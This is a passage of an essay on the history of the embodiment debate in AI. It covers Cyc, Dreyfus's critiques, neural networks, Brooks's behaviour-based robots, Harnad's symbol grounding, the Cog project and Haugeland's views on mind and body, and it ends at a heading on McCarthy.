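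Lenat and Feigenbaum planned three stages. People would enter a large body of knowledge, then the program would learn mainly by reading, and when it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would do its own research. They estimated that the first stage would take under a million frames, 200 person-years of labour and $50 million, spread over about ten years. Several independent estimates gave them the figure of roughly a million frames. One was based on 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each. Another, Minsky's, was based on a person storing four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood, or about 800,000 over 200,000 hours. The team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, entering what the writer had assumed every reader knew. For example, if people use up coke to turn ore into metal, coke and ore must each be worth less than the metal.

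Lenat's estimates of Cyc's chances varied. The profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him asking how many people ever get a "2-10% chance" of dramatically changing the world. On a television programme shortly before the 1992 edition of Dreyfus's book, he gave Cyc a 60 percent chance of success. In 1995 he thought the point where reading could take over was close.

It did not arrive. Two decades later, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a company using Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies, which required people to add new information to the knowledge base. Liu's *Cyc* (2025), an obituary for the project, counted 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 years of labour, and found no evidence of general intelligence. Lenat had expected about a thirtieth as many assertions to be enough. This is good evidence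 that he was wrong about the threshold, but weak evidence about whether intelligence requires a body, since Cyc may have failed because formal sentences are a poor way to store common sense in any machine.

### Describing a body instead of having one

Lenat and Feigenbaum published a longer version of their paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in January 1991. In both versions they listed areas where their approach might not work, beginning with perception and movement. They proposed describing perception, emotion and motion in enough detail for their system, Cyc, to understand people doing these things. On this view, Cyc did not have to get tired as long as it had a good account of what tired people do. They regarded even the supposed limits in principle as engineering problems.

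The same paper notes that almost every sentence in a newspaper uses metaphors, such as a court ruling that pushes a company "to the brink". On its account, these eventually rest on "somatic" primitives, meaning basic bodily ideas such as up, down, pain, cold and inside. Surprisingly, then, Lenat accepted that much of language starts from the body, though he denied that a system needs a body to use it. This comes close to the collective claim, and is more defensible than the position Dreyfus attributed to symbolic AI in general. Lenat also had no interest in human likeness for its own sake. *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge* gives his goal as "mental amplification" rather than an understanding of human thought. But he did need Cyc to read newspapers, which people write for other people.

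Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, replied in the same issue of the journal with "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia". He thought Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone from an attractive intuition to a construction plan without the argument needed to connect them. For Smith, what a representation means depends on how a system uses it and on the circumstances of that use, so a store of explicit statements can't supply its own meaning. He held that an intelligent system has to take part in the world it reasons about. To act on the sentence "The train leaves in five minutes", for example, a system needs some way to keep track of the time and some connection to the station. This is a gap in the plan for Cyc, but a railway's control computer might have both. Smith's argument therefore supports something like the general claim, but gives no particular reason to think a system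 needs a body with arms and legs.

Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, took up one of Lenat's examples, "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Lenat had asked how a program could tell that "it" means the dog here, but would mean the window if the second sentence were "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it." His answer was to give the program more facts. Dreyfus thought readers imagine how they would feel in front of the shop and draw on knowing how to get closer to something behind a barrier. Lenat had left feelings and bodily skills out of Cyc to make the job easier, but Dreyfus pointed out that the program needed them as soon as it had to understand a sentence. When the television programme raised Madeleine, a blind woman who had learned from books read aloud to her, as a counterexample, he replied that she had a body and feelings to learn with.

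Dreyfus next objected that a program takes longer to find the relevant fact as its database grows, whereas people usually find it more easily the more they know about a subject. Lenat admitted that searches slow down. He proposed to wait until the program was large, see what extra knowledge people use to narrow the search, and add that too. Dreyfus answered that the extra knowledge would just be more facts to search.

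Dreyfus also used Pierre Bourdieu's description of a gift-exchanging society where it is an insult to return an identical object immediately, because the return gift must be different and must come later. Lenat could have added this rule to Cyc, since Bourdieu had stated it. Dreyfus's stronger point was that a person who has mastered the practice sometimes gives a new sort of gift, or gives one on a new sort of occasion, and everyone recognises afterwards that it was exactly right. A database of past practice would not contain such cases, and Lenat needed Cyc to understand stories in which they happen, so they are a serious problem for a list of rules. However, Dreyfus attributed the ability to social skill, and a skill acquired by growing up in a culture isn't obviously a bodily skill.

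### From rules to intuition

Dreyfus had said since 1979 that the background of common sense is know-how, but he lacked an argument against people who thought that know-how consisted of unconscious rules. He credited his brother Stuart, an engineer at Berkeley, with providing one. Their 1986 book *Mind Over Machine* described how people acquire a skill, often using chess as an example.

A novice follows rules about features that anyone can identify without understanding the game, such as how many pieces each side has. With some experience, the player starts to notice things that make sense only in context, such as a weakness on the king's side. A competent player sets a goal and focuses on what matters to it in the position. A proficient player sees the whole position as tending towards some outcome, and most masters shown a suitable board will see within seconds that White has to attack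 on the king's side. An expert thinks of the right move without having to work it out, though a grandmaster may still check its consequences before playing it.

Feigenbaum had argued that people who once learned a rule for tying their shoelaces must still be following it unconsciously. The Dreyfus brothers replied that, by the same reasoning, people who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels must now be riding with invisible ones. If experts do not use the rules, an engineer who collects rules from them gets only what beginners need. Nearly every adult is an expert at walking into a room or talking to a neighbour, so common sense would be the largest body of expertise there is. Hubert Dreyfus therefore thought nobody could enter it into a computer as facts. Someone who enters a familiar room ignores the dust, and the window too unless the room is hot, without consulting a list of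 what rooms contain.

The training-wheels comparison shows that Feigenbaum's conclusion did not follow, though it could still have been true. Papert's warning about introspection still applied, since an expert could be following rules too fast to notice. Dreyfus replied that people should trust the experience until psychology or neuroscience gave them a reason not to. His opponents had little evidence beyond the lack of a specific rival explanation, which Newell and Simon had described as the main evidence for symbols. In 1986 the brothers suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations and match new ones against them. Dreyfus later called the idea vague and implausible.

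### Why Dreyfus welcomed neural networks

He found a better answer in neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Its designer gives it examples of inputs with the right outputs instead of writing rules for the task. A procedure then changes the strengths little by little until the network's outputs are close to right.

The idea was old. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) recounted how Frank Rosenblatt built learning machines called perceptrons in the 1950s, and how Minsky and Papert attacked them in a 1969 book. The book's mathematics applied to networks with a single layer of adjustable connections, but readers came away thinking that adding layers would not help. Most researchers gave up on networks, and Rosenblatt lost his funding. But a two-volume work on multilayer networks had 6,000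 advance orders when it came out in 1986.

Neural networks gave Dreyfus a philosophical reason to be pleased, because one called NETtalk seemed to contradict an assumption of symbolic AI. The assumption was that anyone who can do something well must have a theory of it in their head, even if they can't state it. NETtalk learned to read English text aloud by going through several pages with the correct pronunciation supplied for each letter and three characters visible on either side. At first it produced noise, but after many hours of training, native speakers could easily understand it. Researchers then examined the inner units of versions that had started with different random connection strengths, and found no consistent set of features that all the versions had learned. Dreyfus concluded that a system can have a skill without having a theory of it. He conceded in a note that one consistent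 structure had turned up, but he discounted it because it reflected the correct pronunciation as well as the letter. One small network is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, but it was enough to answer people who asked what intelligence could be if not rules.

Neural networks also created a problem for Dreyfus's earlier argument. In 1972 he had declined to take a position on a "child computer" that built up its abilities by learning. Now that people were building roughly that kind of machine, he needed a new reason to doubt that such machines would come to understand the world as people do.

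### Tanks and shadows

His reason was that a network has to apply what it has learned to new cases, and its examples alone don't determine how. He illustrated this with a story about the American army, which may not be historical, since he cited no source. In the story, researchers photographed a forest without tanks on one day and with tanks half hidden among the trees on another, and trained a network to tell the two sets apart. It also correctly sorted pictures it had not seen in training, but it failed on new photographs taken later in the same forest. The pictures with tanks had come from a sunny day and those without from a cloudy day, and the network had learned to detect shadows.

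Two rules fit the training pictures equally well:

| Photograph | In the training pictures? | Answer if the rule is "tanks" | Answer if the rule is "shadows" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, sunny | Yes | Tank | Tank |
| No tank, cloudy | Yes | No tank | No tank |
| Tank, cloudy | No | Tank | No tank |
| No tank, sunny | No | No tank | Tank |

The network's classification fit the data. Nothing in the first two rows favours tanks over shadows, and more pictures taken on the same two days would not have helped. A soldier would have known which difference mattered, because a soldier knows what tanks do. Dreyfus gave another example that involves the body more directly. People see an object and its mirror image as similar, which he attributed to the way their bodies are built. If a network treated mirror images as different but grouped together everything with a red spot, people would call it stupid,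 even if it did so consistently.

The obvious remedy for the tank network is to photograph tanks on cloudy days as well, which removes shadows as an explanation. Dreyfus objected, much as he had about the horse race, that a designer can't anticipate every feature that might matter. Designers could also restrict the network to learning sensible generalisations. Dreyfus thought this worked for toy problems, where everyone agrees in advance on what is sensible. In real situations, it would fix the designer's judgement for one context, and the network could not detect when the context had changed.

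Both answers are good, and neither involves a body. A learner needs some bias towards the generalisations people make, and Dreyfus showed that the examples in a small training set won't supply it. He even suggested that a network might need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain, but he needed a further argument to show that it also needs a body.

### Needs and the human-like body

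In the ordinary training of a neural network, a person decides which answers are right, so Dreyfus thought most of the intelligence belonged to the trainer. He was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from a signal of how well they worked. A backgammon program had already reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, without a human expert's advice on moves.

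In backgammon, however, the rules determine who has won, while in daily life somebody has to decide what counts as success. Here Dreyfus returned to his old argument that needs and emotions guide people without any rule that defines success. The brothers' 1988 article gave the fullest version of the conclusion, that a network could learn from its own experience to make the associations people make only if it had human needs and emotions and a human-like body that moved in the same ways and could get hurt. For example, a creature that can't be injured has no reason to group a hot stove with a barking dog as dangerous.

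In 1992 Dreyfus put the point more cautiously. He wrote that if people's needs and emotions depend on a biological body brought up in a culture, then learning machines had a very long way to go. He gave no argument there that needs and emotions do depend on such a body, and he did not consider whether a machine might learn what people count as success from the enormous amount they say and write about it.

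This version supports the human-likeness claim, because it holds that a system without human concerns will not learn to generalise as people do. For the same reason, it gives some support to the acquisition claim. It does not support the general claim. Dreyfus allowed that a network unlike the brain might find its own generalisations, but objected that people would not accept them as intelligent. That objection is about whether the network could join a human community, and an octopus would fail the same test. Of the remaining claims, the collective one is the hardest for him to exclude, because "a biological body socialized into a culture" does not specify how much the body contributes and how much the culture does.

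He concluded that the builders of symbolic AI had to write down everything a person understands by being a person, while the builders of networks had to make a device enough like a person to learn it. He thought both were very unlikely to succeed but did not say that either was impossible. He wrote that "no one has been able to come up with such a negative proof" against symbolic AI, although he saw no reason to think it could ever succeed and expected it to be over by the end of the century. He was more tentative about networks, and accepted that engineers could in principle copy the brain's mechanisms in hardware, at least for restricted subjects. He doubted networks partly because the brain gathers statistics with hundreds of trillions of adjustable connections, and he thought no foreseeable computer would come close.

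## Building robots instead of reasoning programs, 1986–2007

In March 1986 graduate students at MIT's AI laboratory, which had been hostile to Dreyfus since the 1960s, invited him to explain why AI researchers should study Heidegger. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, recalls repeating his 1972 claim that the meaningful objects people live among are the world itself and not a model of it in the mind. That same year Rodney Brooks, who worked in the laboratory, published the design of a robot that kept no model of its surroundings and consulted its sensors instead. Brooks had started building robots in late 1984 and has denied taking the idea from Heidegger. His robots still gave the dispute new evidence, because they had bodies and almost no descriptions of the world, unlike the bodiless, description-based programs Dreyfus and Lenat had argued over.

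### Planners and layers

Earlier mobile robots sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, made a plan inside the model and then acted on the plan. One was Shakey, which engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s. Brooks points out that once the model was ready, the planner could ignore the actual world, so the world had to stay unchanged. The engineers prepared Shakey's surroundings, and almost nothing in them moved except when a "gremlin" secretly shifted a block, usually once in a run of many hours. Shakey did not perceive the move, and at best registered the change later if the block mattered to its task. A robot cart at Stanford failed because the shadows moved with the sun and upset its estimate of its position. These robots used the most powerful computers available to their builders and spent most of the computing on perception and model-building, but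 were still very slow. The builders expected to deal with changing surroundings once they had mastered static ones, but they never got that far.

Brooks thought researchers had divided up the problem in the wrong way. In "Intelligence without Representation", which he finished in 1987 and published in 1991, he called human-level intelligence "too complex and little understood to be correctly decomposed into the right subpieces" (quoted in Jordanous's 2020 retrospective of the same name). A perception module or a planner does nothing by itself, so it is hard to tell whether its output is useful until the rest of the robot exists. Brooks's *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) proposes dividing a robot by activity instead. Each part connects sensors to motors and does something complete, such as avoiding walls, and engineers add further activities on top.

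His first robot, Allen, measured distances with sonar, which times the echo of a sound, and tracked how far its wheels had carried it. Its lowest layer treated every echo as a push away from whatever had reflected the sound, and the push weakened with the square of the distance. The layer added up the pushes, and if the total was strong enough, it drove the motors in that direction. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was right in front of it as it moved forward. With this layer alone, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, and then scurry away.

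The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds the layer picked a random heading, added the pushes from the first layer, and sent the sum to the motors in place of the first layer's command. If the heading is north and a person is standing to the north-east, the push is towards the south-west, so Allen veers west of north and goes round the person. If the person steps closer, the push outweighs the heading and Allen retreats. No part of the machine represented a person, or even an obstacle with a position. The third layer used the sonar to find distant places to head for, and its heading replaced the random one. The pushes were added to this heading too, so Allen often moved in a different direction. The third layer calculated the difference from the wheel measurements, without any report from the lower layers, and sent down a corrected heading.

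Brooks called the scheme the subsumption architecture because each new layer takes over some of the signals from the layers beneath it and leaves the rest running. Genghis, a one-kilogram robot with six legs, had layers for standing up, walking without sensing, yielding to rough ground, lifting its feet over obstacles and following a warm moving body. The team never had to change a finished layer to add the next one. No part of Genghis recorded the position of the whole robot, or even of one whole leg.

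### Why Brooks thought a body mattered

Brooks wanted robots to be embodied, with bodies that sense and act, and also situated. A situated robot responds directly to its current surroundings, without working from an abstract description of them. In *Flesh and Machines*, a later book, he gave an example of each property without the other. An airline reservation system is situated, because it responds to requests as they come in, but it is not embodied. A robot that sprays paint on cars in a factory is embodied but not situated, because it goes through the same movements whatever is in front of it.

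Brooks's slogan for situatedness was that the world is its own best model, and the robot Herbert took this furthest. Jonathan Connell, a member of his group, programmed Herbert to wander round offices and steal empty soda cans from people's desks. Herbert stored nothing for more than three seconds, and the parts that produced its behaviour sent each other no messages. Once the can-finder had steered the robot into position, the arm's controller detected that the wheels had stopped and began to reach. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would carry on as if it had found one. Herbert neither planned routes nor made maps, though it looked to observers as if it did both. To get home, it used one set of rules for turning at doorways when its hand was empty and another when it held a can. Herbert picked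 up cans more than a hundred times, but it completed the whole task only in a final demonstration, and on average its chips worked loose at least every fifteen minutes.

Brooks gave two reasons why a body was critical. The first is that building a real robot exposes its designer's false assumptions. A researcher with a simulated robot can assume that the senses deliver clean data and that movements go as intended, but these assumptions fail in a real building. Brooks found that puzzles that seem to need reasoning seldom come up there, whereas seeing and moving are very hard. This is good advice about how to do research, and the history of Shakey supports it, but the resulting intelligence might still work without a body. The second reason is that symbols inside a computer lead only to other symbols, and Brooks thought their meaning had to come ultimately from the system's dealings with the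 physical world. This argument would support the general claim that nothing can be intelligent without a body that senses and acts. Brooks defended this argument mainly by citing others, including Smith's reply to Lenat, and Harnad worked it out in much more detail.

In the 1990 paper, Brooks also argued from evolution. By his dates, single-celled life appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago, people in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Nearly all of that time therefore went into developing the ability to move about and sense in a changing world. He inferred that language, expertise and reason must be "rather simple" once that ability is in place. He recognized that the dates could instead suggest that symbols were the key invention, because everything sped up after them. He replied that robots with symbolic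 models performed worse than his own. This was true for getting around rooms, but his approach was designed for that. The dates are also weak evidence about difficulty, because a step that happened once and late may have been a very hard one.

Brooks also drew on studies of brain damage. When one patient, known as TOB, saw a picture of a dolphin, he could talk about its habitat and its training by the American navy. When asked in words what a dolphin was, he thought it was a fish or a bird. He had no such trouble with wheelbarrows. This is hard to explain if people keep their knowledge in one central store, as most AI programs did. Brooks concluded that intelligence does not require a central store, but added that nobody knew whether it required the human arrangement either. Similarly, the fact that people and animals think with bodies does not show that a machine must.

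### Could it get beyond insects?

Brooks believed his approach could be extended to cover "the whole story", including human intelligence, and denied that he privately favoured combining it with reasoning programs. He expected thought and consciousness to emerge as robots dealt with more complex surroundings. When people objected that his robots could not do some particular task, he answered that nobody complains when a medical program cannot climb mountains, and that it is unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying just because it does not play chess. This is a fair reply about the pace of research, but it gives no reason to expect that adding more layers will produce chess or conversation. Brooks himself listed getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate as an unsolved problem.

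David Kirsh had called Brooks's position the most radical in the field in an earlier survey. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, takes Brooks to be saying that about 97 percent of human activity needs no concepts. He found more truth in this than most symbolic researchers would have. Children can drink and swim without a theory of liquids, and someone doing a jigsaw can let the shapes of the pieces and the gaps decide each move, which takes careful looking but little thought. But he questioned how much insects could show about human activity. "Insect ethologists are not cognitive scientists", he wrote, and a robot that wandered, followed corridors and avoided obstacles had not begun to do the other things people do.

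Kirsh held that having the concept of red means grasping that apples and paint can both be red, finding what these cases share, and considering whether something else might be red too. A creature with concepts can recognise that the man in front of it is the one it met last week, or the one it sees in a mirror. It can take advice, leave itself a reminder, or imagine doing something before it does it. Kirsh thought that people do these things often. He also disputed the assumption that conceptual thought must be slow. A speaker chooses among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds, and the choice must involve concepts, though nobody knew how. He asked why people could not do the same in other activities. This was the best argument against extending Brooks's approach to people, because it relied on an ability that they plainly have and the robots lacked.

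Kirsh had framed the issue in terms of concepts because he thought the word "representation" was too unclear to argue about. Toto, a robot built by Brooks's student Maja Mataric, made the difficulty obvious. It explored offices, recognised landmarks such as walls and corridors, and assigned each new one to a small unit in its network. Units for neighbouring landmarks formed links. When a person used buttons to choose a destination, a signal spread along the links from that landmark's unit to the unit for the robot's current position, where it indicated which way to go. Toto plainly had a map, but Brooks replied to critics that he had never rejected all representation, only a central store of symbols that a program could manipulate.

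Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI, went further in "Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation" (1993). They argued that Brooks's machines were symbol systems after all. They counted any pattern that stands for something as a symbol, including a signal that registers an obstacle and leads to a turn. They said the same of Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a video game. Pengi represented "the bee that is chasing me now" rather than a particular bee, such as Bee-27. Vera and Simon saw this as another symbol, with a meaning that depends on the player's situation.

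They were right by their own definition, but it weakened their theory. If any useful signal inside a machine counts as a symbol, then a thermostat has one, and the theory that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols no longer rules out much. Kirsh used a narrower definition, which requires symbols that a system can recombine, as people recombine "red" and "apple". Allen had no symbols of this kind, and the real disagreement between Brooks and Simon was over whether human thought needs them.

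Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, doubted that the body mattered. In *Intelligence without Robots*, his 1993 reply to Brooks, he accepted for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but denied that this required robots. He proposed using operating systems and databases as environments, which are cheaper, make systematic experiments easier, and avoid many hardware problems that he considered peripheral. A program in an operating system can act by moving a file and check the result by listing the directory. Other people change the files while it works, so its environment is real and changes independently of it. In Brooks's terms, the program is situated but not embodied.

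Etzioni's proposal meets most of Brooks's first reason for building robots, because a designer cannot fake a working operating system any more than a working office. It also shows that the general claim depends on what counts as sensing and acting. If listing files counts as sensing, a program can easily meet it without anything most people would call a body. If only contact with physical things counts, the claim's defenders have to explain what physical contact adds, which leads to Brooks's second reason.

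### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Stevan Harnad, a psychologist then at Princeton, gave the best-known version of that reason in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). The paper starts from a thought experiment by the Berkeley philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters by their shapes and gives answers as good as a native speaker's. The man still does not understand Chinese, so Searle argued that a computer doing the same would not understand it either. The characters have meaning only for the people who read them. Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them.

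Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese with nothing but a dictionary written in Chinese. You look up a word and find a string of characters, look those up, and find more characters. A person who already speaks another language might make progress with patience and a good deal of codebreaking, because they can connect the characters to that language and to their own experience. Harnad thought it was impossible to learn Chinese as a first language this way, and he added in a note that access to all of Chinese literature would not help. He said a machine that has only symbols is in the same position.

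Defenders of symbolic AI replied that one need only connect the symbols to the world in the right way, perhaps by adding a camera. Harnad answered that making that connection is most of the work. A system has to pick out horses from every angle and in every light, and tell them from donkeys, and by the time it can do this it hardly needs the dictionary. His own scheme had three levels:

- **Copies of what the senses deliver.** The shapes that horses cast on the retina are an example. By comparing these, a system can judge whether two things look alike, without knowing what either of them is.
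- **Detectors for categories.** These keep only the features that reliably separate horses from the things people might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn them from examples with the right names attached.
- **Names and combinations of names.** Once "horse" and "stripes" each have a detector, "zebra" can simply mean a horse with stripes. Someone who had never seen a zebra could then recognise one at first sight.

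Harnad's position differed from both Lenat's and Brooks's. He kept the symbols but built them up from the senses, whereas Brooks thought that a system in contact with the world did not need them. In *Grounding Symbolic Capacity in Robotic Capacity* (1995), Harnad doubted that robots without symbols would ever reach language. Some had learned to follow walls without being given a rule for it, but he found it hard to imagine a thought like "a zebra is a striped horse" arising the same way. He said he would accept the result if such a robot succeeded.

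Harnad wanted a robot, and not merely a camera, because he argued that nobody outside the system should have to supply the link between a symbol and its object. The system itself should be able to sort, handle, name and describe things as well as people do. He called this standard the Total Turing Test, since a machine would have to match people in dealing with objects as well as in conversation. He thought the ordinary Turing test was not enough, because the man in Searle's Chinese room could in principle pass it by memorising the rules, without understanding Chinese.

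Harnad's scheme, though, gives little support to the demand for a robot. A network can learn to recognise horses from labelled pictures without arms or legs, and in 1990 Harnad explicitly left movement out and assumed that his account of the senses would carry over to it. His zebra example also partly weakens his case, because it shows that a system can learn some words from descriptions alone. If "zebra" can be defined using "horse" and "stripes", it is unclear how many words need direct contact with the things they name, and there might be very few.

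He also wrote, in a qualification people often forget, that grounding is a problem for those who want to model a mind, "not for AI in general". If symbols alone produce the performance an engineer wants, they need not mean anything to the machine. He did suspect that ungrounded programs would keep making strange mistakes. A program might answer questions about a scene perfectly well and then turn out to lack the information that a telephone stays where it is after the caller hangs up and leaves. Researchers called this the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying what changes and what stays the same when something happens. Harnad considered it a symptom of missing grounding.

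### Cog

In 1993 Brooks moved from insect-like robots to a human-like one. He and Lynn Andrea Stein, a colleague at MIT, began to plan Cog, a robot with a head, a torso and two arms, and the Tufts University philosopher Daniel Dennett joined the project. They had two arguments for giving it a human shape. The philosopher Mark Johnson had argued that much of language consists of metaphors drawn from bodily experience, so they reasoned that a robot would need a similar body to form human-like concepts. They also expected people to treat a human-shaped robot somewhat as they treat each other, which would give it a great deal of social experience to learn from. The first argument is a version of the human-likeness claim. For the second, anything else that made people willing to talk to a machine would also work.

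In a 1994 paper that Dreyfus quotes, Dennett listed the talents Cog was to have, including speech, "eye-coordinated manipulation of objects" and various activities by which it would protect, regulate and explore itself. Cog did acquire some of these. It learned to point at what its cameras were aimed at by comparing where its hand ended up with where it should have been. Its arms could turn a crank or work a saw by adjusting their rhythm to the load. Paul Fitzpatrick and Giorgio Metta had it poke things on a table. When the arm struck a toy car, the car moved and the table did not, so the robot could separate the object from its background, which is difficult to do from a still picture. It could then learn that a toy car rolls along its length and a bottle rolls sideways. Having a body made this perception problem much easier, which supported Brooks's view better than anything Allen had done.

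Cog never held a conversation, and its separate skills never combined into anything like a small child's grasp of its surroundings. It had no legs, stood fixed to a base, and ended up in a museum. Dreyfus wrote that it "failed to achieve any of its goals", which is too harsh about the hands and eyes but fair about the rest. Dennett told him that the project had too few graduate students, and that the team was progressing on every goal, only more slowly than expected. Dreyfus replied that the students would have stayed if there had been progress. That does not follow, since students leave projects for many reasons. His better objection was to the assumption that insects and people lie on one scale, so that any improvement on an insect is a step towards a person. His brother Stuart had compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

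In "From earwigs to humans", a 1997 paper whose title echoes Kirsh's, Brooks also wondered whether living systems had some necessary feature that artificial ones lacked, and wrote that "perhaps at this point we simply do not get it". Cog did little to settle the human-likeness claim. It showed that a roughly human shape is not enough, but nobody had given it hunger, tiredness or anything to lose, so anyone who believed that intelligence needs a lived body could say that Cog had never had the right kind of body.

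### Dreyfus on robots and rabbits

Dreyfus thought Brooks had made an important advance by giving up internal models, but objected that his robots respond only to fixed features of their surroundings. Brooks decided in advance that echoes matter to the robot Allen, and how much, and Allen never learns to treat them differently. The frame problem does not arise when only a few things can ever be relevant, so Brooks's robots, in Dreyfus's words, "finesse rather than solve" it. Dreyfus made the same objection to Pengi, although he credited Agre with understanding one part of Heidegger better than he himself had. Pengi follows a rule to kick a block of ice when one is near the player, and playing never changes what the program treats as relevant.

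Dreyfus also wrote that Brooks had put off learning, which was not quite true. By 1991 one of the six-legged robots had learned to walk. It started by flailing its legs chaotically and took about twenty trials per leg, over a minute or two. A switch on its belly registered when it had dropped to the floor. But the robot learned only when to use movements that its programmers had already supplied. Brooks reported that his group had not yet got a robot to learn a new behaviour, and that one attempt had failed. So Dreyfus's criticism holds for the kind of learning he cared about, learning which things matter.

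Dreyfus took his alternative from Merleau-Ponty. He argued that as people learn their way around a city, it comes to look different to them, and the look of a corner draws them to turn. They are not adding facts to a mental map. If a response works badly, they learn to tell apart situations that used to look the same. He concluded that people with this kind of familiarity never have to search a store of facts for the relevant ones, and so never face the frame problem.

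This describes the experience, but Papert's old objection was that describing an experience does little to explain its mechanism. In 2007 Dreyfus finally proposed a mechanism, drawn from the work of Walter Freeman, a Berkeley neuroscientist who had spent years recording the brains of alert, moving rabbits and had built a model of how they learn smells. In the model, a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food, such as a carrot. Connections between brain cells that were active together then grow stronger, by an amount that depends on how well the food satisfied the rabbit's need. The next time the rabbit is hungry and meets a similar smell, its whole olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives smells, bursts into disorderly activity and then settles into a pattern, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Freeman called such a resting pattern an attractor.

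The pattern corresponds to what the smell has meant to the rabbit, and the brain makes no further use of the smell's details. The pattern directly readies the animal to eat the carrot or carry it off. If things go worse than expected, the brain jumps to another pattern. When the rabbit learns a new smell, the patterns for all the others shift a little. Nothing in this process resembles looking up a fact and working out whether it applies. Dreyfus thought this was how a brain could do what Merleau-Ponty had described.

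Freeman's model is attractive, but Dreyfus relied on it to explain a great deal. Freeman did not claim to know in detail how the strengthened connections produce an attractor, and Dreyfus thought the model needed an additional learning process to explain how the rabbit gets to the carrot. One of its supposed advantages is that each new experience slightly changes everything already stored. This is also true of the ordinary neural networks Dreyfus had doubted in 1992, where all the examples share the same connections, although in Freeman's model the animal's own needs drive the learning. Dreyfus then returned to the horse race from his first book, in which almost any fact might turn out to matter, and wrote that the ability to recognize which facts do matter no longer seemed a mystery. But no model had come close to reproducing that ability, and a rabbit's sense of smell is very different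 from a bettor's judgement about a jockey.

The paper did answer two old objections. Williams and Susser had complained that Dreyfus ignored simpler creatures, and his account of significance now covered rabbits as well as people. In 1972 Dreyfus had also thought that digital machines were the wrong kind of machine altogether, and Williams had objected that a computer might simulate whatever an artificial organism did. Dreyfus now accepted that a digital computer could model the brain's activity, because the jumps from one pattern to the next are separate events that numbers can represent. Freeman had already programmed such a model.

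Dreyfus now traced the obstacle to the body alone. A rabbit's patterns depend on what rabbits need, so a machine that was to find things significant as people do would need "a model of a body very much like ours", including its needs, desires, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. This is the clearest form of the human-likeness claim, though, surprisingly, it allows the body to be simulated. Dreyfus thought there was no chance that computers with such detailed models would ever exist. He did not say which items on the list a machine could do without.

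## Allies and critics of Dreyfus in the 1990s

In 1991 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published papers by Lenat, Smith, Brooks and Kirsh. In 1996 it devoted almost a hundred pages of volume 80 to five reviews of the 1992 edition of Dreyfus's book and his "Response to my critics". Collins, one of the reviewers, accepted much of what Dreyfus had argued and predicted but found three faults in the book, and the two men went on arguing for years. The other four reviews bear on whether a mind can be separated from its body, and on whether Dreyfus had shown that symbolic AI was hopeless or only slow.

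### Haugeland on where the mind stops

John Haugeland had defended Dreyfus against Williams in 1974, and he was still an ally when he wrote his review, *Body and world* (1996). In an essay from the year before, *Mind embodied and embedded*, he gave his own version of the argument. He proposed that mind, body and world are so thoroughly mixed that dividing them is a mistake, and he called this "intimacy". Most philosophers would agree that minds depend on bodies and surroundings, but Haugeland thought they still kept Descartes's picture of mind and body as separate things that interact.

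To make the idea more precise, he borrowed the concept of a component from systems analysis. Engineers can divide a television into a power supply, a tuner and a screen because each does its own job and exchanges fairly simple signals with the others. Nobody could explain a television by sawing it into one-inch cubes, because the interactions between cubes would be as complicated as those inside them. By this standard, the mind is a separate component only if its interactions with the rest of the system are simple.

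Herbert Simon had described an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is complicated, but Simon attributed this to the pebbles and ridges and concluded that the ant itself is simple. Haugeland argued instead that if the path depends at every step on close interaction between the ant and the sand, then explaining the path requires treating the two as a unit.

Haugeland then applied the test to the nerves. When someone types the letter A, the brain might send the arm a short instruction, "type A", that would work for any hand, and leave the arm to work out the movements. Or it might send a mass of signals that produce an A only with that person's fingers, given their length, strength and years of practice. In the second case, no point separates thinking from moving. Haugeland favoured this view, and in a passage reprinted in his collection *Having Thought* he describes the nerves as carrying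 "high-bandwidth interactions" with no simple structure. He extended the point to the world outside the body, arguing that a driver gets to San Jose by picking the right road and staying on it, so part of the ability to get there lies in the road.

Dreyfus held much the same view. In a 2002 paper with the same title as Brooks's, *Intelligence without Representation*, he wrote of a "tight connection between body and world". In 2007 he complained that some sympathetic philosophers, who said that the mind sometimes extends into notebooks and tools, did not go far enough. He thought that someone absorbed in skilled activity has no boundary between inner and outer for the mind to extend across.

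Haugeland's account is persuasive for typing but weaker for more abstract activities. Brey found it unclear whether Dreyfus meant that intelligence is spread through the body or only that it cannot develop without one. He thought the first reading was defensible for catching or handling things, where the brain, senses, glands and muscles may form one trained system. He thought it implausible for reasoning and calculation, because people who lose limbs or become paralysed can still think abstractly. Haugeland's typist could still dictate the letter after losing both hands. If human minds are as mixed up with their bodies as Haugeland believed, that supports the human-likeness claim, but it is a fact about how people are built and does not rule out intelligence in a machine with a clean division between its reasoning and its sensors.

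### McCarthy's defence of logic

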